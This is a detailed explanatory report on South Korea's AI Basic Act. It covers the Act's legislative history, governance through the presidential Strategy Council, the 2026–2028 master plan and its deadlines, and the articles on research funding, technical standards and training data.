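# Industrial promotion in South Korea's AI Basic Act and the goal of becoming a top-three AI power

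## What the AI Basic Act is and who carries it out

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a national law that sets rules for companies that develop or use AI and commits the state to building up an AI industry. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) administers it. Article 1 lists three purposes: to protect human rights and dignity, to improve the quality of life and to strengthen national competitiveness, as translated in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The government wants South Korea to become a "top-three AI power", behind only the United States and China. The first national plan under the Act, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), adopts that goal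 as its vision.

### What a "basic act" is

The AI Basic Act and the AI Framework Act are the same law. The Korean word *gibonbeop* literally means "basic act", but CSET's translator explains that the Korea Legislation Research Institute's guidelines call for "framework act" instead. Korea has such acts in many fields, including the Framework Act on Health and Medical Services and the Basic Education Act, which the AI law refers to in its definitions.

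A basic act sets the direction of policy in a field and establishes who should lead it. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes it as a type of law that outlines the direction of industrial development and regulation. Most of the detail comes from elsewhere. The president issues an enforcement decree without a vote in the National Assembly, the science ministry and its agencies write guidelines, and the yearly budget determines how much money goes to any promised support. Older laws on personal information, copyright and telecommunications also apply to AI businesses, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* points out.

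Article 32, for example, places safety duties on companies whose AI systems meet a threshold for training computation. The Act doesn't specify the threshold, but the subordinate rules set it at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). The government can therefore change it without asking the Assembly to amend the Act.

Under Article 5, the AI Basic Act applies to AI matters unless another law has special provisions. Like other basic acts, it does not rank above other statutes as a constitution does. The government would like it to have more influence than this. On 6 November 2026 Ha Jung-woo, standing vice chair of the presidential council on AI, said that ministries should follow a common direction, centred on the Basic Act, when they write or amend their own laws (조 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). At the same meeting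 the council decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before drafting new ones (김 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and security, which fall outside the Act, are to get separate legislation. These plans are government policy and do not prevent a later Assembly from passing an AI statute that departs from this approach.

### How the Act came about

The first bill reached the Assembly in July 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning*, and discussion continued for more than four years. After the general election of April 2024, members of the new Assembly introduced new bills, which a subcommittee consolidated that November. Official accounts put the number at 19, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* counts 20. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists the 19 by sponsor,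 with five from the party then in government, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both. Sponsorship from both sides probably helps to explain why the law survived the change of president in 2025 with its structure intact.

The merged bill cleared the Assembly's science committee on 26 November 2024 and its Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, according to the OECD's *AI Basic Act* (2026). The full Assembly passed it on 26 December, and it was promulgated as Act No. 20676 on 21 January 2025. The government then had a year to prepare, and it issued the enforcement decree, No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, one day before the law took effect.

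By then the Assembly had already changed the Act. Act No. 21065 of 1 October 2025, which reorganised the government's ministries, made only incidental changes to it. The more substantial Act No. 21311 combined nine separate revision bills. The Assembly approved it late on 30 December 2025, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025), although DLA Piper dates the vote to the 31st. It was promulgated on 20 January 2026, and most of the changes took effect together with the Act two days later. The parts that needed a revised decree, including support for startups and help with the cost of AI services for people who cannot easily afford them, were delayed six months, as the Korean technology outlet Digital Today explained at the time. They came into force on 21 July, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), a day after the government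 amended the decree through No. 36506.

MLex describes Act No. 21311 as largely a legal footing for initiatives that the government had announced after the original law passed. In those cases the policy came before its legal basis, although officials may describe the policy as resting on the law.

A further amendment passed in October 2026 requires producers of training data from government projects to link it to AI Hub, the state's public data platform, according to 이 (2026) in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*. More amendments may follow. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026 alone. Most of the bills 안 describes deal with regulation, covering dangerous models, AI agents, labels on AI output, and AI in the management of workers. They hardly address industrial promotion, apart from one bill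 to make non-personal training data easier to use.

### The world's first AI law, or the second

Korea's act is described both as the first of its kind and as the second, after the European Union's. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) calls it the first official national comprehensive framework, and in the same sentence places it after the EU's. *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, places Korea second after the EU. The sources agree on the facts. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before Korea, but the EU is not a country. Its rules also phase in over several years, whereas almost all of Korea's took effect on a single day. For that reason, Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* could call Korea the first country to enforce such an act while acknowledging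 that the EU had legislated earlier.

The claim that Korea was first also depends on the word "comprehensive". Japan's law on AI, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), took effect on 4 June 2025, more than seven months before Korea's. But it is a promotion law, with chapters on general provisions, basic measures, a national plan and a strategy headquarters, and no chapter on penalties. Taiwan promulgated its own basic act, 總統府's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), on 14 January 2026, eight days before the Korean law took effect. The claim is therefore defensible only if it means that Korea was the first country, as opposed to a bloc of countries, to enact a single statute that both promotes AI and puts binding duties on the companies that supply it.

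### The six chapters

The official English version of the Act from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which includes changes up to January 2026, has the following structure.

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, scope, relationship to other laws |
| II. Governance | 6–12 | Master plan, presidential council, AI Policy Center, AI Safety Institute |
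| III. Technology and industry | 13–26 | Research, standards, training data, help for firms, skilled people, clusters, data centres |
| IV. Ethics and trustworthiness | 27–36 | Ethics principles, certification, labelling, safety, high-impact AI |
| V. Supplementary provisions | 37–41 | Funds for the industry, statistics, investigations |
| VI. Penalties | 42–43 | Penalties and administrative fines |

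The promotion provisions, the articles on planning and state support for the industry, make up all of Chapter III and most of Chapter II (Articles 6 to 11). Article 37, on securing funds, is separate, in Chapter V. Articles 17-2, 22-2 and 22-3, all in Chapter III, do not appear in the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) version of the original law.

Lawmakers often say that 80 to 90% of the Act is promotion, according to Lee. By the definition above, promotion provisions make up 24 of the Act's current 46 articles, or a little over half. Getting near 90% requires counting everything outside Articles 31 to 36, the six that place obligations on companies, so the definitions, the ethics principles and the fines would all count as promotion. Article counts are a crude measure, since a single article on data centres can matter more than five on committees. Still, the lawmakers' figure is better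 read as a statement of intent than as a description of the text.

In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that South Korea was the first country to combine AI strategy, promotion and regulation in a single law. ITIF thinks this increases both the gains if the law works and the damage if any part of it is badly designed. It approves of the strategy and, with reservations, of the industrial policy, but thinks the regulation is blunt enough to undermine both.

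The regulatory half of the Act is short. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or high-impact AI, and must label generated content, with a clear notice on anything a viewer could mistake for reality (Article 31). "High-impact AI" means AI in listed fields, such as health care, hiring, lending or nuclear safety, where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Developers of the largest systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life (Article 32). Companies must check whether their systems are high-impact (Article 33), and those that offer such systems need a risk management plan, human oversight and a way to explain results (Article 34). Larger foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country (Article 36). The Act does not ban any particular use of AI. Fines are capped at 30 million won,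 roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government has postponed them for at least a year. Digital Today reports that during that time the government plans to investigate only in extreme cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

### Duties and powers

Some articles of the Act require the state to do something, and others only allow it to. English legal drafting usually marks a duty with "shall" and a power with "may". How much anyone can expect from a promise of support depends on which of the two it is.

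Article 6 requires the minister to draw up a three-year master plan and carry it out. Shin & Kim's summary uses the Korean form for an obligation, 수립하여야 ("must draw up"). Some English accounts omit this obligation, including the OECD entry, which incorrectly says the minister "may" establish a plan. However, missing one of the plan's targets is different from failing to have a plan.

Under Article 40(3), after an investigation has found a violation, "the Minister may order the artificial intelligence business operator to take necessary measures", according to the official English text quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The minister can also decide not to issue an order. The promotion provisions include discretionary powers too. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Article 25(2) allows the government to give AI data centres administrative and financial support. The government could spend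 trillions of won on data centres or nothing at all and still comply with that article.

Article 35 falls between a requirement and an option. Companies "shall endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights, which means they must try, but the Future of Privacy Forum read the assessments themselves as voluntary.

### The ministry, the council and the minister

The science ministry does most of the work under the Act, both promoting the AI industry and regulating it. Its minister draws up the master plan, runs most of the support programmes, enforces companies' obligations and oversees the AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. Other regulators keep their own fields, such as the Personal Information Protection Commission for privacy and the Fair Trade Commission for competition, and DLA Piper concludes that Korea has no single supervisory authority for AI.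 Lee wrote that, as of July 2026, the government had still not acted on Article 11's provision for an AI Policy Center.

The Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Strategy Council) sits above the ministry and approves the master plan. The president chairs it, and its members are ministers and outside experts. It began work in September 2024 as the National AI Committee. A presidential decree enlarged and renamed it in September 2025 (ITIF report), and Act No. 21311 then added the new name to the statute.

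Bae Kyung-hoon has been the minister since 2025. He previously headed LG AI Research, which develops the EXAONE family of language models. He succeeded Yoo Sang-im, who was minister when the Act passed, and has also been a deputy prime minister since autumn 2025. When the ministry published the draft enforcement decree for comment in November 2025, Bae called it an "institutional cornerstone" for Korea's rise to global leadership in AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

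## The three-year master plan and the council that approves it

The AI Basic Act contains general promises about building an AI industry, and the three-year master plan turns them into tasks for particular ministries. The first plan runs from 2026 to 2028 and contains 326 recommendations, about four fifths of them due before the end of 2026. The Act gives the Strategy Council the role of approving the plan, but the council also drafted much of it.

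### How Article 6 works

*The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's Vietnamese summary of the Act as first enacted, outlines the procedure the minister must follow. The minister first has to hear the views of the central government agencies concerned and of local governments, and may ask them and public institutions for documents. The Strategy Council then reviews the draft plan and decides whether to approve it. After that, the minister carries out the plan.

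Other ministries can comment on the plan during consultation but cannot veto it. A ministry that dislikes its assignments can object again in the Council, where many ministers have seats, but the president chairs the Council and will usually have an opinion on the matter.

Changes to the plan go through the same steps, except that the minister can make minor ones without asking the Council. Moving a deadline by a few months might reasonably count as minor, but dropping a national goal or adding a new area of policy should not.

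Article 6 also lists what the plan must contain:

- the basic direction and strategy of AI policy
- training for specialists, and other groundwork for developing and using AI
- legal, institutional and cultural measures for a healthy "AI society", including the spread of AI ethics
- sources of funding and directions for investment
- measures for fairness, transparency, accountability and safety
- the direction of AI technology, and responses to change in education, work, the economy and culture
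- anything else the minister considers necessary to promote AI and strengthen international cooperation

A minister could meet the obligation to cover all seven subjects without committing to a single number or date. The first plan is much more specific than it has to be, but it doesn't follow the list closely. None of its 12 fields is devoted to funding or to trust and safety, and these subjects come up inside other fields. For example, tax relief for investors appears under data centres, and a scheme for "red teaming" AI in the public sector, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, appears under security.

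### Who sits on the Strategy Council

The original Article 7 provided for a committee of up to 45 members, chaired by the president, with one vice chair. The members were to be the heads of the relevant ministries, the officials responsible for AI in the National Security Office and the presidential office, and experts appointed by the president.

Before the Act took effect, President Lee Jae-myung issued a decree on 4 September 2025 that expanded the council to 50 members and three vice chairs, according to Shin & Kim. The decree also made the post of civilian vice chair, now held by Ha Jung-woo, full-time and gave seats to the ministers of defence, health and welfare, environment, labour, and small businesses.

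The decree also expanded the Council's work to include setting a national vision and long-term strategy for AI, coordinating policies and projects between ministries, and checking progress and results. Shin & Kim thought the old committee had mostly given advice and expected the new one to act as a control tower. MLex's *South Korea enacts regulation on reorganized national AI strategy committee* (2025) describes the new committee as the highest-level body for reviewing and deciding national AI policy.

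The decree also made vice ministers from the member ministries and deputy mayors from local governments chief AI officers, who meet in their own council. The president picks that council's chair from the members of the Strategy Council. Ministers have many other duties, so the officers' council probably matters more to daily coordination than the Strategy Council does.

For a few months the decree did not match the Act, which was due to take effect in January 2026 with a smaller committee and a single vice chair. The Assembly fixed this through Act No. 21311. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* lists the Council's reorganisation first among the amendment's main points. The change took effect together with the Act, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The Council is now more durable because abolishing it takes a vote in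 the Assembly, whereas a president can replace a body that rests only on a decree by issuing another decree.

### What the Council decides

The Council approves the master plan and any changes to it, and reviews how ministries carry it out. It also decides on research and investment strategy, infrastructure such as data centres, the use of AI in industry and government, and international cooperation. It is responsible both for finding and improving regulations that hold the AI industry back and for policy on regulating high-impact AI. It therefore has to weigh promotion against protection, much as the science ministry does one level below.

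Article 9 covers conflicts of interest, under the title "Exclusion of, challenge to, and recusal by member" in the official translation from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). A body that includes outside experts in decisions on AI investment needs such rules because some of those experts may work for companies with a stake in the outcome.

Under Article 10, the Council can set up standing subcommittees, special committees for particular issues and panels of advisers. In September 2025 it had eight subcommittees, which ITIF lists as technology innovation and infrastructure, data, global cooperation, society, science and talent, defence and security, industrial applications, and public-sector applications. Each helps review the government's AI budget. The full Council seldom meets. It held its first plenary on 8 September 2025 and its third on 6 November 2026, so the smaller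 groups have to do most of the work.

Article 11 allows the minister to designate an AI Policy Center to supply technical expertise for the master plan, study how AI affects society and the economy, and forecast what new laws the country might need. The minister had not designated one by July 2026. The first plan came out only weeks after the Act took effect, which left hardly any time for a center to contribute. The government has enough time to set one up before it prepares the plan for 2029 to 2031.

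### Is the Council a "master regulator"?

Article 8 is the most disputed of these provisions. It allows the Council to make recommendations to government agencies and AI companies about the proper use of AI, AI ethics, and safety and reliability. If the Council recommends that an agency change a law or an administrative system, the agency must draw up a plan to do so.

ITIF argues that Article 8 goes too far by letting one body dictate regulatory changes to every ministry, which creates a "de facto master regulator". The health ministry understands the risks of medical AI, the Financial Services Commission understands algorithmic trading, and the transport ministry is best placed to handle autonomous vehicles. A central body's knowledge of each field is too shallow, even with expert subcommittees. ITIF expects its rules to be too rigid for safe products and too weak for dangerous ones. It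 wants the Assembly to amend Articles 7 to 9 so that the Council keeps its authority over strategy and resource allocation but not over regulation.

ITIF also argues for central coordination, because one body with a single vision can direct money and talent to the areas that matter most, while separate ministries might spread them over unconnected projects. The master plan contains plenty of evidence for this. It describes chip policy as split between ministries. Three laws cover the management and sharing of data, and four bodies supervise the field or settle disputes in it. Planning for data centres involves the ministries for science, climate and energy, land, culture and the oceans, none of which could do it by itself.

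The objection is weaker than the phrase "master regulator" suggests. Article 8 requires an agency to plan an improvement, but it doesn't let the Council write the new rule. The Assembly must still vote to change a statute. The Council has more influence over decrees and guidelines, which don't need a vote, but the ministry still drafts them. The ministers whose expertise ITIF wants to protect also sit on the Council, and the 2025 decree added several more of them.

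ITIF's amendment might not change much in practice either, because most of the Council's influence comes from the president's role as chair. Even without a legal duty to respond, a minister would find it awkward to ignore the Council's recommendations.

The Council takes an interest in regulation. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, the science ministry reported its draft enforcement decree to the Council on 8 September 2025. The ministry published the draft for comment about two months later. In November 2026 the Council adopted principles for all future AI legislation, which favour clarifying companies' existing obligations over adding new ones. So far, the Council seems more likely to hold sector regulators back than to impose rigid rules on them. ITIF might welcome that, but a central body would still be overruling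 the specialists.

### How the first plan came about

At its inaugural meeting on 8 September 2025, the Council set only the direction of the Korea AI Action Plan: the vision of becoming a top-three AI power, three policy pillars and 12 strategic fields. Lee likewise describes that meeting as a discussion of the plan's direction. None of the tasks, recommendations or deadlines were final yet. ITIF reported that the Council adopted the plan as its master plan that month, which is too early.

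The Council then spent three months on the text. Its eight subcommittees and six task forces held about 100 meetings and a two-day debate, and the ministries' chief AI officers discussed the results. A draft was ready in November. The Council presented it to journalists on 15 December, briefed 330 organisations on 30 December and invited comments from the public. The final version dates from 10 February 2026 or later that month, since it mentions a cabinet decision of 10 February.

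The plan was finished after the Act took effect, so it is the first plan under Article 6 rather than a policy carried over from before the law. ITIF's approval of Korea's strategy in 2025 applied to the institutions and the general direction, because nobody could yet judge the plan's contents.

The plan's cover names both the Strategy Council (국가인공지능전략위원회) and the science ministry. Under Article 6, the ministry drafts the plan and the Council approves it, but here the Council's own groups prepared the draft that it later had to approve. The Council is also responsible for nine of the recommendations and checks whether ministries have carried out the rest. This arrangement speeds up the work and gives the plan political weight, but it leaves no one inside the system with much reason to call the plan unrealistic.

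### What the plan contains

The 12 fields fall under the three pillars as follows.

| Pillar | Fields |
|---|---|
| AI innovation ecosystem | "AI highway" (computing, data and security); next-generation technology; skilled people; AI models; regulatory reform |
| Nationwide transformation through AI | Industry; public services; regions; culture; defence |
| Contribution to a global "AI basic society" | Work, welfare, education and daily life; international initiatives |

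The "AI basic society" means using AI to support people in everyday life, for instance through a welfare system in which people no longer have to apply for benefits before getting help. Other fields respond to particular events. For example, the section on public services calls for redesigning government computer systems after a fire at the National Information Resources Service on 26 September 2025 led the president to demand fundamental improvements.

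The fields contain 99 tasks. Each task explains a problem and then gives one or more recommendations, which typically name the ministry responsible, what it has to produce and the quarter in which it is due. Although they are called recommendations, the plan describes them as things that ministries have to carry out.

Some of the goals are very ambitious. The government wants South Korea to rank first in the world in both manufacturing and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines) by 2030, and among the top three countries for humanoid robots by 2028. The recommendations attached to these goals are far more modest, because a ministry can carry them out without bringing the country any closer to the goal. The science ministry had to produce a comprehensive plan for physical AI by the end of March 2026, and the industry ministry had to produce one for humanoid robots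 by the same date.

Much of the document follows this pattern. Under the first 13 tasks, which cover infrastructure, security and new technology, 16 items were due in the first quarter of 2026. Of those 16 items, 13 were themselves plans, strategies, policies or roadmaps. The other three were a set of quality standards for public data, a consultation with researchers on a proposed law, and the founding of a national institute for AI in science.

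It makes sense to begin with more planning, because a document that covers the whole government can't settle the design of a robotics programme. The ministry that runs the programme should do that. But a high completion rate in 2026 would therefore mainly show that officials had written the documents they were asked to write.

### Who has to deliver, and by when

The summary of the plan breaks down the 326 recommendations by the ministry or body in charge.

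| Lead body | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Science and ICT | 121 |
| Education | 32 |
| Industry | 31 |
| Interior and safety | 25 |
| Defence | 23 |
| Health and welfare | 17 |
| Small businesses and startups | 12 |
| Land and transport | 11 |
| National Intelligence Service | 10 |
| Strategy Council | 9 |
| Others | 35 |

The science ministry leads on 37% of the recommendations, almost four times as many as any other body. The ministry also has regulatory work to do, and any shortage of staff or money there would slow the whole plan.

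Defence and intelligence account for 33 of the plan's recommendations, about a tenth of the total, although the AI Basic Act doesn't apply to defence and national security. The plan is broader than the law that requires it, so for these recommendations the government has to rely on its general authority over ministries and on other statutes. The plan also limits what the National Intelligence Service may do. The agency's AI work has to focus on national security, it can help with private-sector matters only when another ministry asks, and it must report its activities and budget to the Assembly as the law requires.

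Of the 326 recommendations, 266 (82%) were due in 2026, the first of the plan's three years. Of these, 81 were due in the first quarter and 185 between April and December. The other 60 are due in 2027 or later.

Ministries had at most seven weeks between the final text and the deadline for the 81 earliest recommendations. They had known about the draft since November, and much of the work was probably under way. Some deadlines may have been set for work that a ministry was about to finish anyway. In that case, the first-quarter results would look good even if the plan had changed nothing.

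Many deadlines also depend on one another. In one security task, for example, the government wants to let outside experts legally look for weaknesses in computer systems, report them and have them fixed, as the United States and the EU already do. The Strategy Council was to prepare a roadmap for this by March 2026. The science ministry and the National Intelligence Service then had until December to run a pilot, write guidelines and choose an organisation to manage the system. Legal changes based on the pilot are to follow in 2027. If the roadmap came three months late, the pilot would have to be shortened or the legal changes delayed.

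Another set of deadlines concerns the government's own organisation. The Council had until June 2026 to define the roles of three national chief officers, for AI, data and technology. The ministries were to turn this into a detailed plan by September and send the necessary bills to the Assembly by December. The Assembly has no deadline for passing them, so a ministry may meet its own deadline years before the reform takes effect.

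### The national superintelligence institute

Task 13 is one of the few in the first part of the plan that involve creating a new institution, provisionally named the "national superintelligence institute." The institute would develop advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

The plan proposes an independent national institute that takes long-term responsibility for the most advanced technology, and it supports the proposal by comparing Korea with the United States. The American government supports shared computing for AI researchers and advanced work through its defence research agency, DARPA. In November 2025 it also announced the Genesis Mission, which links federal data, supercomputers and laboratories to speed up science with AI. In Korea, government institutes, private laboratories and universities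 each pursue their own small projects. According to the plan, this is why nobody invests heavily over a long period and why the country has no adequate strategy for attracting top researchers.

The science ministry had to complete a plan for the institute by the end of June 2026, in consultation with the budget ministry. The plan was to cover support for leading researchers, funding, guarantees of independence and any changes to the law. The institute was to open by the end of December. Six months is very little time to find a director, staff, a budget and enough computing power for a laboratory meant to alter the global balance in AI. A small office with a few staff could meet the deadline, but it would do little to achieve that goal.

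The legal basis may be easier because Act No. 21311 added Article 22-3 to the AI Basic Act. The Korea Legislation Research Institute translates the article's title as "Establishment and operation of research institutions for securing AI technology". That fits a body of this kind, although an institute also needs a budget.

The institute's purpose is also in some tension with its place in the government. Its founders want it to be independent and to think long term, but the same recommendation ties it to making Korea one of the top three countries in AI technology by 2030. That leaves a new laboratory only four years to show results, and a government that needs them by then will find it hard not to interfere with the research.

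On 6 November 2026, less than two months before the institute was due to open, the Strategy Council decided to create a task force on the national response to superintelligence. 김 reports that the task force aims to identify ten additional tasks for the action plan by June 2027. This suggests that the Council no longer thinks a single research institute can handle superintelligence, and that other parts of the plan need to change as well.

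### From planning to delivery

The 6 November meeting was the first full session with Ha in charge. He presided in place of the president, and about 60 people attended, including ministers, outside members and the heads of related agencies, according to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. Ha said the Council was entering its second year and now had to go beyond its plans and produce results that people and companies could feel.

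The Council decided to set up seven task forces for problems that involve several ministries or don't fit into the existing organisation. Three report directly to Ha and cover opportunities for young people, superintelligence and international cooperation. The other four deal with cyber resilience, culture and content, training data, and a "full stack" of Korean AI, from chips to finished services.

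김 gives the targets for several of them:

- The cyber resilience group has until March 2027 to develop a system for checking AI security. It also has to prepare at least three scenarios for how AI data centres would recover from several failures at once.
- The training data group must work out how to obtain at least a trillion tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that models learn from.
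- The full-stack group is to test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips, develop three services and put them to use in at least five places in government or industry.

These targets are smaller than the goals in the master plan, and better because they are easier to verify. Anyone can check whether five sites are using a service, but it is much harder to agree on which country ranks first in physical AI. The full-stack group also has to show that its products work together and that someone uses them, so writing another strategy won't be enough. The superintelligence and training data groups still have the older kind of target, which is a list of tasks and a plan.

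At the meeting, the Council left open each task force's staff, performance measures and timetable. It planned to settle these with the ministries during November and start work at the end of the month. By then, most of the master plan's first-year deadlines had passed or were only weeks away, so the task forces are too late to help with most of the recommendations due in the first year and will mainly affect 2027.

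Some parts of the plan have already produced results. The AI Hub amendment of October 2026 matches a recommendation in the plan that the science ministry propose such a law by June. The plan also aims to break down barriers between agencies in public services, and since September the interior ministry has been testing a system that lets public bodies search for and use each other's data. The system served 848 institutions by the November meeting and had 54,768 shared datasets registered as of October.

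These steps are useful but relatively easy. The AI Hub amendment needed support in the Assembly but little new money, and the data system connects information the government already has. The harder parts of the plan require scarce researchers, electricity, large investments or customers who choose Korean products over foreign ones, and a ministry can't produce any of these by meeting a deadline.

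At the meeting, Bae Kyung-hoon also said he wanted to connect the ministries' AI policies with large public and private investment projects and to respond in time to changes abroad. Two weeks earlier, according to an interview headline listed by ZDNet Korea, Ha had said that investment in Korean models and infrastructure was paying off and that the real contest was starting now. Both men seemed to see more work ahead after the plan's recommendations were completed.

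### Does a three-year cycle suit AI?

According to the plan's section on defence, AI has a development cycle of three to six months, so the armed forces can't buy it the way they buy traditional weapons, which takes more than ten years. The same reasoning applies to the master plan, because by that estimate AI will go through six to twelve development cycles before the government has to write a new plan.

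A three-year plan still suits much of what it covers. Power connections, data centres and university programmes take years to build, and companies are more willing to invest if they expect the policy to last. Several targets therefore run beyond 2028. For example, the government wants to raise Korea's share of the world market for system semiconductors, the chips that process information, from about 3% to at least 10% by 2030. Writing a new plan every year would not speed that up, and it would take officials away from carrying out the work.

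Some policies depend on what AI can do at a given moment, such as which kinds of models to support, which skills to teach and which security threats to prepare for. Any detailed choice about these that seemed right in February 2026 could be out of date well before the end of 2028.

The early deadlines are a partial solution. Four fifths of the recommendations are due in 2026, so the first plan is in practice a one-year programme with some longer projects. The government made few detailed commitments for the later years, when its assumptions would be least reliable. This leaves room to adjust, but little is planned for 2027 and 2028 unless the Council adds more.

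Article 6 sets three years as the maximum gap between plans and lets the minister change a plan at any time with the Council's approval. The ten tasks on superintelligence are due in June 2027, halfway through the first plan's term, which would be a natural time for a formal revision. Ten new national tasks could hardly count as a minor change, so they should go through consultation with ministries and local governments and then to the Council for a decision.

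Such a revision would be most useful if it also dealt with the old recommendations. The government could publish which of the 326 it has completed, which are late and which no longer make sense. Otherwise, ministries may end up with two overlapping sets of assignments and could blame any missed deadline on changed priorities.

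## State support for research, standards and training data

Articles 13, 14 and 15 cover research, technical standards and training data. They open the Act's chapter on technology and industry, in a part the Korea Legislation Research Institute translates as "Establishment of Foundation for AI Industry". A company that pays for any of these can't keep all the benefits, because competitors learn from published research, follow the same standards and can train on shared data. ITIF supports a strong public role for this reason, but objects to parts of the wording.

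Korea already had laws that could support AI research, including ones on intelligent robots and supercomputing, but they had no provisions for obtaining training data. The Act allows the government to fund research and write standards, and requires it to run a public platform for training data. From April 2027, people who produce such data in government projects will generally have to share it there.

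### Research funding under Article 13

Article 13 allows, but does not require, the government to fund projects that track technology trends abroad, encourage cooperation or help bring research results to market. The government may also fund research on the safe use of AI, including safety functions, privacy protection, methods for assessing AI's effects on society, and other safeguards for people's rights and dignity. The article doesn't set a budget for any of this.

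The enforcement decree determines which projects qualify. According to ITIF, the September 2025 draft said a project should fit national AI policy, help build or use training data, support industrial growth and jobs, bring economic benefits, and be practical and technically feasible. Some of these criteria may have changed in the final decree.

ITIF objects that Article 13 fixes research priorities that ought to change with the technology. The science ministry already manages national research under the National R&D Innovation Act of 2020. ITIF argues that naming ethics and safety topics in a statute may steer money towards work that isn't the most urgent or promising, and may leave Korea out of step with research elsewhere. It wants the Assembly to delete the list and let the ministry maintain and update a research roadmap instead.

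This problem is less serious because Article 13 permits the government to fund the topics it names but doesn't reserve money for them. The ministry could spend nearly all the money on better robots and still comply. The draft criteria also favour jobs and economic returns, and none of the criteria that ITIF lists is about safety. The requirement that projects be practical is probably a bigger obstacle to speculative research than the list of safety topics.

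Lawmakers also had reasons to put safety in the article. Law usually lags behind technology, 양 explains, but with AI, states want to promote the industry early and also feel pressure to control its harms in advance, because those harms could be unlike any before. Korean lawmakers combined the two aims in their bills. According to Asia Business Daily's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry*, when a lawmaker named Jo proposed one of these bills, existing laws were too thin to support or regulate the industry properly, and civic groups were worried about the lack of safety measures.

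ITIF's argument for public funding also applies to safety research. A company can charge more for a more capable model, but it gains much less from a privacy protection method that every competitor can copy. If the state should pay for what the market neglects, safety research deserves public money more than most commercial work does.

### AI research institutes

Act No. 21311, the amendment promulgated in January 2026, lets universities, companies and other bodies found institutes for developing and using AI if the science minister gives permission (Article 22-2).

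The revised enforcement decree contains the conditions. In the draft that Shin & Kim summarise, Articles 16-2 to 16-4 set requirements for an institute's facilities, staff and finances, and list the support the state can offer, such as research funds, infrastructure and administrative help. The government approved the revised decree on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), a week before the new rules came into force.

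Companies could do AI research without this permission, and LG AI Research was developing language models well before Article 22-2 existed. The new status presumably appeals to companies because of the support that comes with it. How much it appeals will depend on the budget, since the decree can list kinds of support without guaranteeing any amount.

Article 22-3 seems to be meant for the state's own plans. MLex (2025) reported that the amendment wrote into law a national AI research institute that the government had already announced. *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025) also mentions measures to prepare for artificial general intelligence. A national institute with that purpose is quite different from one that a university or company founds for itself. The institute in question is most likely the national superintelligence institute planned for December.

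No institute appears to have opened under either article so far. In May 2026, Shin & Kim presented Article 22-2 as an opportunity for universities and companies but named no applicants. The detailed rules took effect on 21 July, so founders have had less than five months to meet the requirements, obtain permission and open an institute.

### Who should write the standards?

Technical standards are specifications that many companies share, such as a format for describing a dataset or a method for measuring a model's accuracy. They help products from different companies work together and let buyers compare them.

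Article 14 allows, but does not require, the government to create, revise and distribute standards for AI technology and to support companies and private bodies that do the same. It does require the government to strengthen cooperation with international standards organisations.

ITIF thinks companies, rather than the government, should develop AI standards through recognised bodies. It wants the government to bring companies together, coordinate its own agencies and help Korean firms gain influence abroad. Officials may write standards that lag behind industry practice and that nobody outside Korea adopts. ITIF asked the ministry to make industry's leading role clear in the enforcement decree.

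But the government does need to write some specifications. It owns large amounts of data and buys AI products for its own offices, so it has to decide what format and quality it expects. The master plan called for quality standards for public data by the end of March 2026. Governments are also more involved in international standards work than ITIF's account suggests, since a government agency represents Korea in the International Organization for Standardization.

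ITIF's warning is more persuasive for commercial products that change quickly, such as AI agents. US and Chinese companies have much more influence over how those products connect with other software. If Korea adopted its own specification, Korean firms might have to build one version for the home market and another for export.

### Training data and AI Hub

Article 15 imposes the most duties of the three articles. The science ministry must lead policies to increase the production, collection and use of data for training AI models. It must also operate a central platform for this data, whose name ITIF translates as the "Integrated Provision System". Paying others to build and supply datasets is optional.

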